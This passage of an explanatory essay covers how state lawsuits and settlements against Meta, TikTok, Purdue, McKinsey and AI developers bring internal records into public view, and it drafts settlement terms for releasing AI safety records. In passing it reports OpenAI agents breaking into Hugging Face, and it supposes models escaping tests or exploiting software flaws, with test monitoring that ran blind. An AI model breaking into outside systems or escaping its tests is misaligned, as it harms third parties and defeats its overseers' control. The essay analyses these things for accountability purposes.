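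The same mistake could do much more damage in an AI case. If a complaint quoted a transcript of a model exploiting an unfixed software flaw, anyone who copied the blacked-out lines could paste them elsewhere and read the method. The state's lawyers should delete such text from the public version rather than draw a box over it. A botched redaction also makes the next company less willing to trust a state's promise of confidentiality.

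### Briefs, exhibits and a judge's order

School districts and other plaintiffs had also sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, and a federal court handled their cases together with the states'. In November 2025 a brief of more than 200 pages became public, but the documents it cited stayed sealed (The Markup, 2026). It described Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen of what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

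Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the case, released more records in June 2026. Meta had asked for summary judgment, and both sides had attached internal documents and asked to seal many of them. At a hearing on June 26, she called the number of Meta's requests "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. Three days later, she ruled that Meta's calling a document confidential or proprietary was not enough reason to seal anything cited in her ruling, though she let the parties hide employees' names. She left the other sealing disputes for later.

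The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the documents and gives their docket numbers, so a reader can request each one. It cites a 2019 Instagram study which reported that addiction was common on the app and most likely among older teenage girls. According to a 2023 presentation, 56% of the teenage Instagram users surveyed had difficulty managing their time on social media. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agreed under oath that the company knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The judge compared such records with public statements, including Instagram head Adam Mosseri's 2021 statement to Congress: "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive."

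These documents entered the ruling because Meta filed its motion. An AI developer that asks a judge to end a case early will face the same problem, since the state can respond with the developer's internal files. The developer could avoid this by not filing, but it would give up its best chance of winning without a trial.

Gonzalez Rogers also said she would let the states present evidence of what Meta knew but didn't say, even though they had made no failure-to-warn claim, according to Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026). An AI developer that a state sues only for deception may therefore have a harder time excluding evaluations of a danger it never mentioned.

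### The New Mexico trial

At a trial, lawyers read documents aloud, witnesses explain them under oath, and the exhibits normally become public. New Mexico's case against Meta reached a jury in early 2026, a little over two years after the state sued. According to MLex, the state contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with internal research, much of which the company had kept secret. After nearly seven weeks, the jury found on March 24 that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta said it would appeal.

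The jury found 37,500 violations of each of two provisions and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought roughly $2 billion based on 208,000 monthly teenage users, a count it said Meta had supplied, according to Quartz.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million toward young people's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million, and to accept five years of court supervision. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he likened the platforms to factories, a traditional source of public nuisances. He refused to mandate strict age verification, leaving that to the legislature, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta must report publicly to the court on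 its compliance twice a year, so the case will keep producing information.

### The trial in Oakland

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of the 29 states in the federal case to try their consumer-protection claims. The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers and an advisory jury of eight. In *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, Bansal (2026) expected it to last six to eight weeks, but it ended on August 26, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. New Mexico, Florida and Texas are not listed as participants.

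Eight days of proceedings brought out some new material. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. Lawyers also questioned Mosseri about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teenagers' safety. He denied a cover-up and said, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

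The settlement also stopped disclosures that were about to happen. Jurors never heard from Zuckerberg (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Two days before the deal, the states had asked the judge to make Meta review all of its privilege claims again. They argued that it was "logically impossible" for the company to have described the wrong standard in only one document, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. The judge raised her own concerns about privilege when she approved the deal, but the parties no longer had a trial to prepare for.

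In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), Meta and the states say they had been negotiating for more than two years. Fear of further testimony may have helped close the deal, but so may the potential penalties, which Meta had told the court could reach $1.4 trillion. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists time limits for teenagers, an independent auditor and a ban on deceptive safety claims, but no release of documents. A newspaper can still ask for sealed exhibits in the court file, but it has little hope of getting records the states never filed, because protective orders usually require the parties to return or destroy them after a case.

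The table shows how long each disclosure took. For Meta, the count starts with the multistate complaint, except for the New Mexico estimate.

| What became public | Route | Time after the state sued |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's investigation of underage live streams | Failed redactions | A few days |
| Reports of children under 13 on Instagram | Complaint with most redactions removed | 1 month |
| Meta's estimate of children receiving sexual harassment | New Mexico's complaint with fewer redactions | 6 weeks |
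| Project Mercury's results | Another plaintiff's brief | 25 months |
| Instagram's 2019 study of teenagers | Judge's order | 32 months |
| Lawyers' changes to a safety report | Trial testimony | 34 months |

The quick disclosures came from records the states had obtained before suing, so the full wait also included the investigation. A state that sues an AI developer without first obtaining its files, as California did, will probably wait years for disclosure unless the judge sets an early trial date.

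### What selective quotation can hide

TikTok said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", according to Michigan Public. Companies say this about almost every complaint, and it is often partly true. A state's lawyers read thousands of pages and quote the lines that help their case, which is their job. Until the court releases the documents, people outside the case can't check whether the surrounding text changes the meaning of a quote.

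The most widely repeated number in the TikTok case needs more context than it got. MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* quotes the complaint as saying that "all it takes to hook an average user is viewing 260 videos", and that someone could do this in under 35 minutes because videos can be as short as eight seconds. That time assumes eight-second videos throughout. At an average of 30 seconds, 260 videos would take 130 minutes. NPR described the 260 figure as TikTok's estimate of when a viewer forms a habit, while the state called this addiction. On air, NPR said "a teenager" instead of "average user", according to the transcript from Connecticut Public (2024).

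A researcher wrote that Project Mercury showed "causal impact on social comparison", meaning how much people compare themselves with others. That is a narrower finding than an effect on depression or anxiety, though a headline described the study as "causal" evidence of harm. The quoted lines also don't give the size of any effect. The full study would show whether the plaintiffs left out a strong result or a weak one, and would let outside researchers judge Meta's claim that the method was flawed.

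Companies also select which findings to publish. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Meta's researchers found that 55% of Facebook users had "mild" problematic use. In a 2019 paper, Meta's researchers reported only an upper bound of 3.1% for problematic use, a figure that the brief says covered severe cases. Someone who read only the paper would underestimate how much the researchers had found. A headline citing the 55% figure, read without the brief, might lead people to think that most users were addicts.

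A Meta employee wrote "IG is a drug", which a defense lawyer would call a joke. The rest of the message is better evidence. The employee wrote that Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "freaked out when I talked about dopamine" during a review of research on teenagers. If that is accurate, the employee had raised the subject with him directly. The state would want the date of that review, because Mosseri told Congress in 2021 that he did not believe the research showed addiction.

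A trial deals with selective quotation better than a complaint does. If one side introduces part of a document, the other can usually insist that the jury see the rest at the same time if fairness requires it. Witnesses can also explain what they meant. But the Oakland trial ended in its second week, probably before Meta began its case, so the public heard mostly the evidence the states had chosen.

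A company that thinks a quotation is misleading can generally publish the whole document, because a protective order restricts what the other side does with it. Meta did something like this in 2021, when it released two internal slide decks on teenagers with its own annotations after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on them. A company may have good reasons not to publish, such as its employees' privacy or other pending lawsuits. But readers can reasonably become suspicious if it complains for years about missing context that it could quickly release.

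Large collections let readers check the evidence themselves. In 2021 an anonymous sender gave a Harvard lab more than 800 internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had copied. The lab opened a searchable version in October 2023, according to GIJN. Haugen chose what to copy, but readers can see the whole chat thread around a damaging line. In the OpenAI case, readers can't tell how typical the thirty published excerpts from the agents' reasoning are.

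### Judging a story about "unsealed documents"

Four questions will catch most of the problems.

1. **What is the source?** A complaint or brief is one side's argument, while an exhibit is the record itself. A judge's order is more neutral, but when a company asks for summary judgment, the judge must read the evidence in the state's favor. Gonzalez Rogers's quotations from Meta's files are therefore not findings that Meta lied.
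2. **Is it complete?** A quotation should lead to a whole document, with its attachments and replies. If the exhibit is still sealed, nobody outside the case can check the quotation.
3. **When did someone write it?** A document from before a public statement can show that the company knew the statement was false, but a later one can't. The date also helps in judging the company's reply. Plaintiffs alleged that Meta had once tolerated repeated violations by accounts involved in sex trafficking, and Stone answered by describing the company's current policy, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported. That doesn't contradict an allegation about the past.
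4. **Who chose it?** The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, published a report on what it called "smoking-gun evidence" from the social media cases. The documents may well be damning, but a reader should open a few that the group didn't highlight.

Suppose a headline reads "Unsealed files show AI developer knew its tests ran unmonitored". The developer's safety report, published in March, said that "tests run in isolated, monitored environments". The story relies on a complaint that quotes an engineer's message, "half of these ran blind". When the exhibit becomes public, it shows that the engineer wrote the message on May 4, after the report came out, and that a colleague replied, "only the dry runs, no model loaded".

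The reply may clear the developer, because a dry run without a model has nothing to monitor. If the monitoring logs show that models were running, the message still can't prove that the developer lied in March, since it came two months later. It could prove that the developer knew by May 4 that its report was wrong, and the state would then ask how long the developer left the report on its website.

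## Writing settlement terms that release the records

Meta's settlement with 47 states will probably keep most of the company's records secret. States can prevent this through the terms they sign. In the opioid cases, they signed some settlements that kept a company's records secret and others that made them public. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, signed both kinds.

### How two settlements buried Purdue's records

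Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that patients were unlikely to become addicted. In May 2007, 26 states and the District of Columbia settled with the company for $19.5 million. Purdue promised to change its marketing and to look out for suspicious prescribing, but it did not have to publish the files that investigators had gathered.

A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal marketing crime the same month. In October 2006, a Justice Department lawyer had written a memo proposing an indictment of Purdue itself. Doctors, patients and other states' lawyers did not know about the memo until the *New York Times* revealed its contents in 2018, eleven years after the plea. It is now public in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma J.A. volume 1* (2023), a collection of documents from the company's bankruptcy.

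Kentucky stayed out of the 2007 deal and sued Purdue that October. Greg Stumbo, the attorney general at the time, claimed the case could lead to a $1 billion settlement, according to WEKU (2017). A later attorney general, Jack Conway, settled for $24 million over eight years in December 2015, a few weeks before leaving office. The state also agreed to destroy or return its copies of the 17 million pages Purdue had produced, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*, which counts documents rather than pages.

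Four months before the settlement, Kentucky's lawyers had questioned Richard Sackler, Purdue's former president, under oath. ProPublica's *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler’s Long-Sought Deposition* says this was believed to be the only time a member of the family had answered questions under oath about OxyContin's marketing. The 337-page transcript remained under seal.

The attempt to keep the records secret failed because Kentucky's lawyers had filed some of them, including the transcript, at a courthouse in rural Pike County. In March 2016, the health-news site STAT asked a judge there to unseal them. The judge agreed, and Purdue appealed. According to PBS's *Purdue’s Secret OxyContin Papers Should Be Released, Appeals Court Rules*, the appeals court found that unsealing was well within the judge's discretion. In August 2019, more than three years after STAT's request, the state's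 Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

It is not clear how much of the evidence survived. WUKY's *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public* (2019) reports that 17 million pages were being shipped after the ruling, but ProPublica and PBS say the sealed file held only some of the documents. Either way, if the state's lawyers had settled before filing anything, STAT would have had no court file to unseal.

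### Massachusetts publishes first

Massachusetts Attorney General Maura Healey sued Purdue and members of the Sackler family in June 2018. Her complaint quoted at length from the many internal company emails and board papers her office had obtained. Purdue and the Sacklers tried to keep much of the complaint redacted, but a judge refused. The full text became public on January 31, 2019, before the parties could decide in settlement talks what would happen to the records.

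The complaint quoted Richard Sackler telling guests at the OxyContin launch party that a "blizzard of prescriptions" would bury the competition. It also quoted a 2001 email in which he wrote that the company should "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". Purdue accused Massachusetts of cherry-picking. Within two months, the Tate galleries in Britain and the Guggenheim Museum in New York said they would accept no more Sackler donations.

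The complaint's effect on the family's reputation probably also changed the negotiations that followed. Once the worst quotations are public, a company gains less by paying to keep the rest secret, so a state that publishes them early can later get documents released in exchange for smaller concessions.

### The settlements that published records

McKinsey, a consulting firm, advised Purdue and other opioid makers on how to increase sales. In February 2021 it settled with 47 states, five territories and the District of Columbia for $573 million and agreed to publish its records of that work. The records were released on June 30, 2022, almost 17 months later. UCSF's *New Documents Show McKinsey’s Role in Opioid Epidemic* reports that the release contained more than 114,000 documents, dating from 2004 to 2019. The settlement also required McKinsey to tighten its rules on keeping documents,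 because two partners had discussed deleting files about Purdue. One of them later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice.

The McKinsey files went to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, which UCSF and Johns Hopkins University launched in 2021. State settlements helped pay for it. In May 2022 the archive held about 1.5 million documents, or 7.8 million pages (Glantz, 2022, *Here’s an approachable introduction to the growing collection of industry insider documents*). About 1.4 million of those documents came from one bankrupt drug maker, Mallinckrodt (Kurtzman, 2022, *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*). By April 2026 the archive had grown to over 16 million pages (HIFA, 2026, *Opioid drugs (41) What is the role of the pharmaceutical industry?*).

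North Carolina used the same approach with Juul, the vaping company, which it accused of marketing to teenagers. In June 2021 it became the first state to settle with Juul, for $40 million over six years, and the terms required the company's records to go to a public archive. Other states later got similar terms. As a result, UCSF's library held 4.9 million Juul documents by early 2026 and was still adding more.

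### The Purdue bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing about 2,600 lawsuits. It offered early on to publish core records about its marketing, and in 2021 it expected to start with about 13.7 million documents (Purdue Pharma, 2021).

Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia held out for better terms. Fifteen of those states accepted a deal in July 2021, the judge who mediated told the court in *Mediator's Report* (Chapman, 2021). The Sacklers added $50 million in cash, agreed to pay another $50 million sooner, and accepted limits on putting their name on buildings. Purdue greatly expanded the release of documents. The new cash added only about 1% to the $4.275 billion the family was already paying, so the documents must have been a large part of why the fifteen states accepted. The New York Attorney General (2021) advertised a release of more than 30 million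 documents, including lawyers' communications about the original approval of OxyContin.

Eight other states and the District of Columbia appealed, and the Sacklers eventually offered at least $1.175 billion more to settle with them, according to the bankruptcy court's ruling on the final plan. The fifteen states may therefore have gotten too little for their support, but in July 2021 they could not have known how well the appeal would go.

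Then in June 2024 the US Supreme Court struck down the plan because it protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not consented. The parties renegotiated, the bankruptcy court approved a new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026 (Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness*, 2026). The documents were not at issue in the Supreme Court case, but their release was part of the plan, so it was delayed too. The 2021 terms would have let a library publish even the privileged documents by June 30, 2025. Under the new settlement, some privileged documents will become public only after six years, according to Lake County News' *$7.4 billion settlement reached with Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family*.

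Purdue Pharma's *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan As Confirmed Nov 18 2025* (2025) covers more than 13 million documents (over 100 million pages) that the company produced in earlier cases, and an estimated 20 million more that it collected but never produced. It also covers deposition recordings and every list of documents that Purdue withheld as privileged. A law firm that Purdue chose is screening the material for protected information and must use its best efforts to finish by about May 2027. The documents then go to an oversight board, whose fourteen members represent groups with claims against Purdue (Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*). Nobody who has worked for Purdue as a director, officer, employee or lawyer can serve on the board.

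The release has a budget of $39 million, or about $1.20 per document. Only $2 million of it was due when the plan took effect, and the rest comes with later payments. The UCSF Industry Documents Library quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office as expecting the documents to join the existing opioid archive. They would make the archive several times larger.

Lake County News also reports that the release will include records of whether Purdue obeyed its 2007 settlements with the states, so the public will be able to check the company's compliance about twenty years after it settled.

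The 2021 Purdue terms remain the best model for drafters because they deal with problems most settlements ignore. Purdue gave up privilege over fourteen categories of legal advice, including advice on sales training and its dealings with the Food and Drug Administration. It could not black out the names of its directors, employees or lawyers, or any trade secret in a document more than five years old. Anyone who received legal protection under the plan also gave up any contractual right to keep the documents confidential.

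The terms had a serious weakness, though. Anyone who thought Purdue had wrongly withheld something had one to two years to make the case, document by document. If they lost, they might have to pay the fees of the lawyers defending the secrecy. Few journalists would take that risk, and nobody could check 33 million documents in that time.

| Settlement | Money | Records released | To whom and when | Exempt | Who paid for the archive |
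|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 states and D.C. with Purdue, 2007 | $19.5 million | None at the time | Compliance records are due in the Purdue release | Everything | No archive |
| Kentucky with Purdue, 2015 | $24 million | None, and the state agreed to destroy or return its copies | Some to the public from 2019, after STAT's court fight | Everything | No archive planned, though UCSF now hosts the records |
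| 47 states with McKinsey, 2021 | $573 million | Over 114,000 documents | Opioid archive, June 2022 | Work unrelated to opioids | Partly state settlements |
| North Carolina with Juul, 2021 | $40 million | Yes, part of 4.9 million Juul documents | UCSF, with additions still arriving in 2026 | Privileged material, among other things | Unclear |
| Purdue bankruptcy plan, in effect since May 2026 | Up to $7 billion from the Sacklers | Over 30 million documents | Oversight board by about May 2027, then the public | Most legal advice, protected personal and business information | $39 million from the settlement |

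The amount of money a state wins is a poor guide to whether it gets documents. North Carolina received a similar sum to Kentucky and got the records published. The size of the release also varies for reasons unrelated to how well the state drafts the terms. McKinsey had to release only its files on opioid work, while Purdue had already collected tens of millions of documents for earlier cases.

### What states have obtained from AI companies

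States have settled with few AI companies so far. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patient records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never invented something dangerous. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain how it calculated the figure or have an independent auditor check it. It must also answer the attorney general's requests for information.

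Requiring a company to show how it calculated a figure suits AI well, because customers can't check the figure themselves. But the settlement didn't require Pieces to publish the tests behind its original claim, so hospitals that relied on the figure still can't tell whether it was slightly wrong or off by a factor of a hundred.

In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its automated lending models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models and report to the attorney general. The public sees those reports only if the attorney general decides to publish them.

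The most important agreement so far was reached without a lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it, but they agreed not to object in exchange for promises from OpenAI. The main promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, are below.

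| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What California gets to see |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors of the for-profit company consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues | Nothing specified |
| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can veto the company's safety decisions | The contract that creates the veto, and any material changes to it |
| 11 | The committee can stop a model's release | Advance notice of material changes to its authority |
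| 12 | OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Nothing specified |
| 17 | The company publishes a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission | Whatever OpenAI puts in the report |
| 18 | Senior executives are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a nonprofit board committee twice a year | "Timely information" about operations |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of California | The notice, with all the important facts |
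| 20 | The nonprofit pays for experts to help the state review those changes | Information relevant to the notice |
| 23 | The agreement doesn't affect other cases | Nothing new, but California keeps its power to subpoena and sue |

No clause expressly entitles California to a safety evaluation or an incident record. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months later, and none of these clauses plainly required the company to tell the state. A state lawyer could argue that information about a loss of control over agents is information about "operations" under clause 18. But that clause requires only that OpenAI work with the office before a meeting to agree on an agenda and provide information, which OpenAI could do with a presentation.

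The limit on clause 20 is particularly odd. The agreement lets California demand the facts and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense if OpenAI wants to move its headquarters to Nevada, but not if a model escapes from a test. It leaves the state's ordinary powers intact, and California used them in September when it sent a subpoena.

The annual report has a similar problem. It must "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, which encourages OpenAI to report good news, and the agreement doesn't list what it should include. OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, so the first report fell due around the end of October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for it, including when the safety committee had delayed a model and how it learned of incidents before the Hugging Face attack. These are good questions, but the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to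 answer them.

The agreement also defines the safety committee's authority by referring to an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) noted that outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what the committee can do.

The same statement makes a reasonable case for the agreement. The attorneys general could already check on OpenAI if they chose to, but now they have regular meetings with the people in charge and specific promises to enforce. California's decision not to object also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, so a false account of the company's safety practices during the review could reopen the matter. And because the nonprofit has a right to the company's research and staff, the attorney general could use the state's charity laws to demand safety records from the nonprofit,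 though this is less direct than having a right to the records.

OpenAI's agreement with California is a signed letter, not a consent judgment. If OpenAI breaks it, the state has to ask the San Francisco Superior Court to find a breach before anyone can face contempt.

Delaware's terms are similar. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent more than a year on the review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The commitments she announced include advance notice of significant governance changes but not a right to safety records.

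The two attorneys general had more bargaining power that month than they are likely to have again, because OpenAI needed them not to object. They used it mostly to protect the nonprofit's control of the company. That was a sensible priority under charity law, and at the time no OpenAI model was publicly known to have broken into another company. But a clause requiring OpenAI to send the state every incident report its safety committee received would have been only a small burden on the company.

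### Five terms that would release AI safety records

Suppose a state is settling with the developer whose safety report said that "tests run in isolated, monitored environments". These draft terms cover what the developer must release, what it can withhold, when it must deliver, who keeps the records and what happens if it doesn't comply.

> *Scope.* The Company will release (a) every record it gave the State in this case, and every deposition; (b) the results of every safety evaluation since January 1, 2025, including evaluations of models it has never sold; (c) every alert, message, report and transcript about a model reaching a system that staff did not mean it to reach, and a random sample, drawn by the State, of its other test transcripts; (d) every draft of any public statement about isolating or monitoring tests; and (e) every list of records it withheld as privileged.

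A settlement term that covered only the records the state already has would reward a company for stalling. If California settled with OpenAI on those terms today, the public might get a few dozen redacted messages. The Purdue plan avoids this by including the 20 million documents that the company never produced. The random sample lets researchers estimate how common escapes were, which they couldn't do from the escapes alone.

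> *Exemptions.* The Company may black out only (a) legal advice, other than advice on what to tell the public about safety; (b) instructions that would help someone attack a computer system or make a weapon; (c) test questions still in use; (d) trade secrets less than two years old; and (e) users' personal details and the names of staff below vice president, which it will replace with a code for each person. It will publish a list of everything it blacks out, with dates and reasons.

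Purdue's five-year limit on trade secrets would not work here. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago, so a developer could treat its whole commercial history as secret. A two-year limit would be long enough for most methods to lose their value to rivals. Purdue couldn't hide its employees' names, but a developer's junior staff are more likely to have raised the alarm. Replacing their names with consistent codes would let a reader follow one engineer's warnings from message to message without exposing the engineer.

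> *Timetable.* The Company will release depositions within 60 days of signing, incident records within six months, and all other records in quarterly batches, finishing within 18 months. It will release details of a software flaw 90 days after the software's maker fixes it. These duties begin on signing and continue even if a court strikes out any other part of this settlement.

Because of what happened in the Purdue case, the last sentence separates the records from any dispute over money or legal immunity. The quarterly batches would also give the state an early warning if the company were falling behind.

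> *Custodian.* The Company will deliver the records as searchable text to a university library that the State chooses and will pay the library's costs in advance. The Company will have no say in how the library arranges or describes the records. The State will keep its own copies at least until the library confirms that it has all the records.

When the tobacco companies ran their own document websites, researchers depended on the companies to keep the sites working until UCSF copied the documents. At Purdue's rate of $1.20 per document, releasing two million records would cost the developer about $2.4 million. AI records would probably cost more, because a test transcript can be longer than a shelf of books and an expert has to check it for dangerous passages.

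> *Enforcement.* The court will enter these terms as its order. A court-appointed reviewer, advised by an expert in AI security, will decide disputes, and the Company must justify everything it withholds. Anyone may challenge a redaction at any time without having to pay the Company's legal costs. An officer of the Company will swear that each batch is complete, and the Company will pay $100,000 for each day a batch is late.

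This term reverses the Purdue rule that put the burden on the person asking. The change could attract many careless challenges, so the reviewer should be able to reject repeated ones without a hearing. The sworn statement matters most for incident records, because outsiders can't tell whether an incident was left out of the archive or never happened.

### What the company would want in return

A developer would first ask the state to drop its claims for the whole period that the records cover. That is fair if the state has seen the records before it signs, since otherwise it could be forgiving conduct it doesn't know about. The developer would also want to admit no wrongdoing and to be able to retrieve anything it released by mistake. It would also want a protection included in Purdue's 2021 terms, that releasing some legal advice does not waive privilege over other advice on the same subject.

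The main obstacle to these terms is that families suing over a chatbot, business customers, investors and every other state could use the released documents against the developer for free. Purdue's bankruptcy dealt with most claims against the company together, so publishing its records did it little further harm. OpenAI is solvent and preparing to sell shares to the public, so publication would put it at far greater risk.

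Suppose our developer expects publication of the records to cost it $300 million in later lawsuits, and the state can win at most $50 million at trial, as in the earlier example. The developer could offer $100 million for a settlement that doesn't release the records. The state would get twice the most it could win in court, and the developer would still save $200 million. The losers would mostly be the later plaintiffs, many of them in other states, who aren't part of the negotiation.

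An attorney general who accepts isn't necessarily corrupt or foolish. The $100 million could pay for a lot of counseling in schools, and a trial might produce nothing. Kentucky had been fighting Purdue for eight years when it took the $24 million, and people there were dying of overdoses. An attorney general about to leave office may also prefer a guaranteed result to a better one that a successor would get credit for.

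A coalition has different incentives from a single state because its members include many of the states that would otherwise lose. If the 42 states investigating OpenAI settled together, the company would have to account for all of their claims in the settlement price, and the states would share the benefit of the records. They could also end most of the company's exposure to attorneys general at once, which no single state can do. Fifteen states negotiated as a bloc over Purdue's documents and got far more than the company had first offered.

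Some state laws restrict secret settlements. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act voids agreements that conceal a "public hazard", meaning a product or condition that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. If Florida settles with OpenAI, that law could prevent the company from paying to keep information about ChatGPT secret, though OpenAI would probably argue that a chatbot doesn't meet the law's definition of a hazard.

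States may also want to accept less disclosure to get records sooner. Minnesota waited 45 months for its tobacco settlement, and in that time an AI developer could retire every model the state was asking about. A state might reasonably let a developer withhold its training methods permanently in exchange for its incident records within six months, while the same kind of model is still in use and other developers can learn from the failures.

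An attorney general who agrees not to publish the records can still refuse to destroy the state's copies. The company would pay somewhat less, but the records would still exist if a later attorney general, another state or a committee of Congress needed them. If the state destroys its copies, it depends on the company's, which the company may be free to delete when its duty to preserve evidence ends.

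## How the threat of litigation changes what companies write down and study

A settlement that publishes every safety evaluation is hardest on the developer that ran the most evaluations. Business groups and defense lawyers see this as a flaw in any use of litigation to expose records. They argue that a company's study of a danger can become evidence against it, so its lawyers discourage the study or discourage staff from writing plainly about what they found. In their view, the company then finds fewer dangers or loses track of those it has found, and the public ends up less safe than if nobody had sued.

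There is good evidence that lawyers discourage companies from writing down and studying risks. It is harder to show that companies discover less as a result, and harder still to show that this harms anyone.

### What a candid finding can cost

Meta's own research on teenagers helped states win a settlement of up to $17 billion, so its lawyers had reason to worry about that research. Juries can also react badly to a company that has studied a risk carefully. Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated in a 1973 memo that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. In 1999, lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo against the company. A Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later cut to about $1.2 billion.

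The economist Kip Viscusi tested this reaction in a study published in 2000. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of a car maker that had decided against a safety improvement. They were more inclined to punish the company if it had weighed the costs and benefits first, and they awarded more if it had put a higher value on each life. This is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly is being more careful. But the car maker left the danger in place in every version, so the study provides little evidence about how jurors would treat a company that found a danger and fixed it.

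### Teaching staff what not to write

Google has done more than most companies to limit its written record. Edelman's *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* describes a 2008 memo in which Kent Walker, then general counsel, warned employees about putting frank ideas into documents that opponents might use against Google. The memo also announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time. Later training, called "Communicate with Care", told staff to avoid words such as "dominance" and encouraged them to copy lawyers on sensitive emails.

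The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020. The US Department of Justice (2023) told the court that Google kept deleting "history off" chats every 24 hours for nearly four years, and stopped only when the government was about to ask for sanctions.

Three federal judges have criticized Google's record-keeping, but only James Donato, in Epic Games's case, let the jury hold the missing chats against the company. Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, wrote in 2024 that he was startled by how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail", but imposed no sanction. Leonie Brinkema, who heard a case about advertising technology, found a "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" that "may well be sanctionable", but declined to punish it then, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025).

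Google lost all three cases despite its guidance, though the guidance may have made the cases longer and weaker. The records concerned competition, so they don't show that Google studied safety any less.

Courts can sanction a company for deleting chats it had a duty to keep, but a company that teaches its engineers to phone each other instead of writing usually risks no penalty.

Some legal advice about what employees should write is harmless or even useful. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that lawyers routinely tell employees to label opinions as opinions and not to write "this is negligence" in their notes. If an engineer writes that a model "escaped" when it only sent a request that was blocked, the record is misleading, and a lawyer who objects is improving it. Legal advice becomes a problem when a lawyer objects to a statement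 because it is true.

### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2025 the public got an unusually direct look at lawyers doing this. The District of Columbia, which is suing Meta over harm to teenagers, received four documents from the company in discovery and noticed that they described advice from Meta's lawyers. Meta took the documents back, claiming privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and in October ordered Meta to return them to the District.

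According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over young users. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove findings showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of litigation risk. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had used the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

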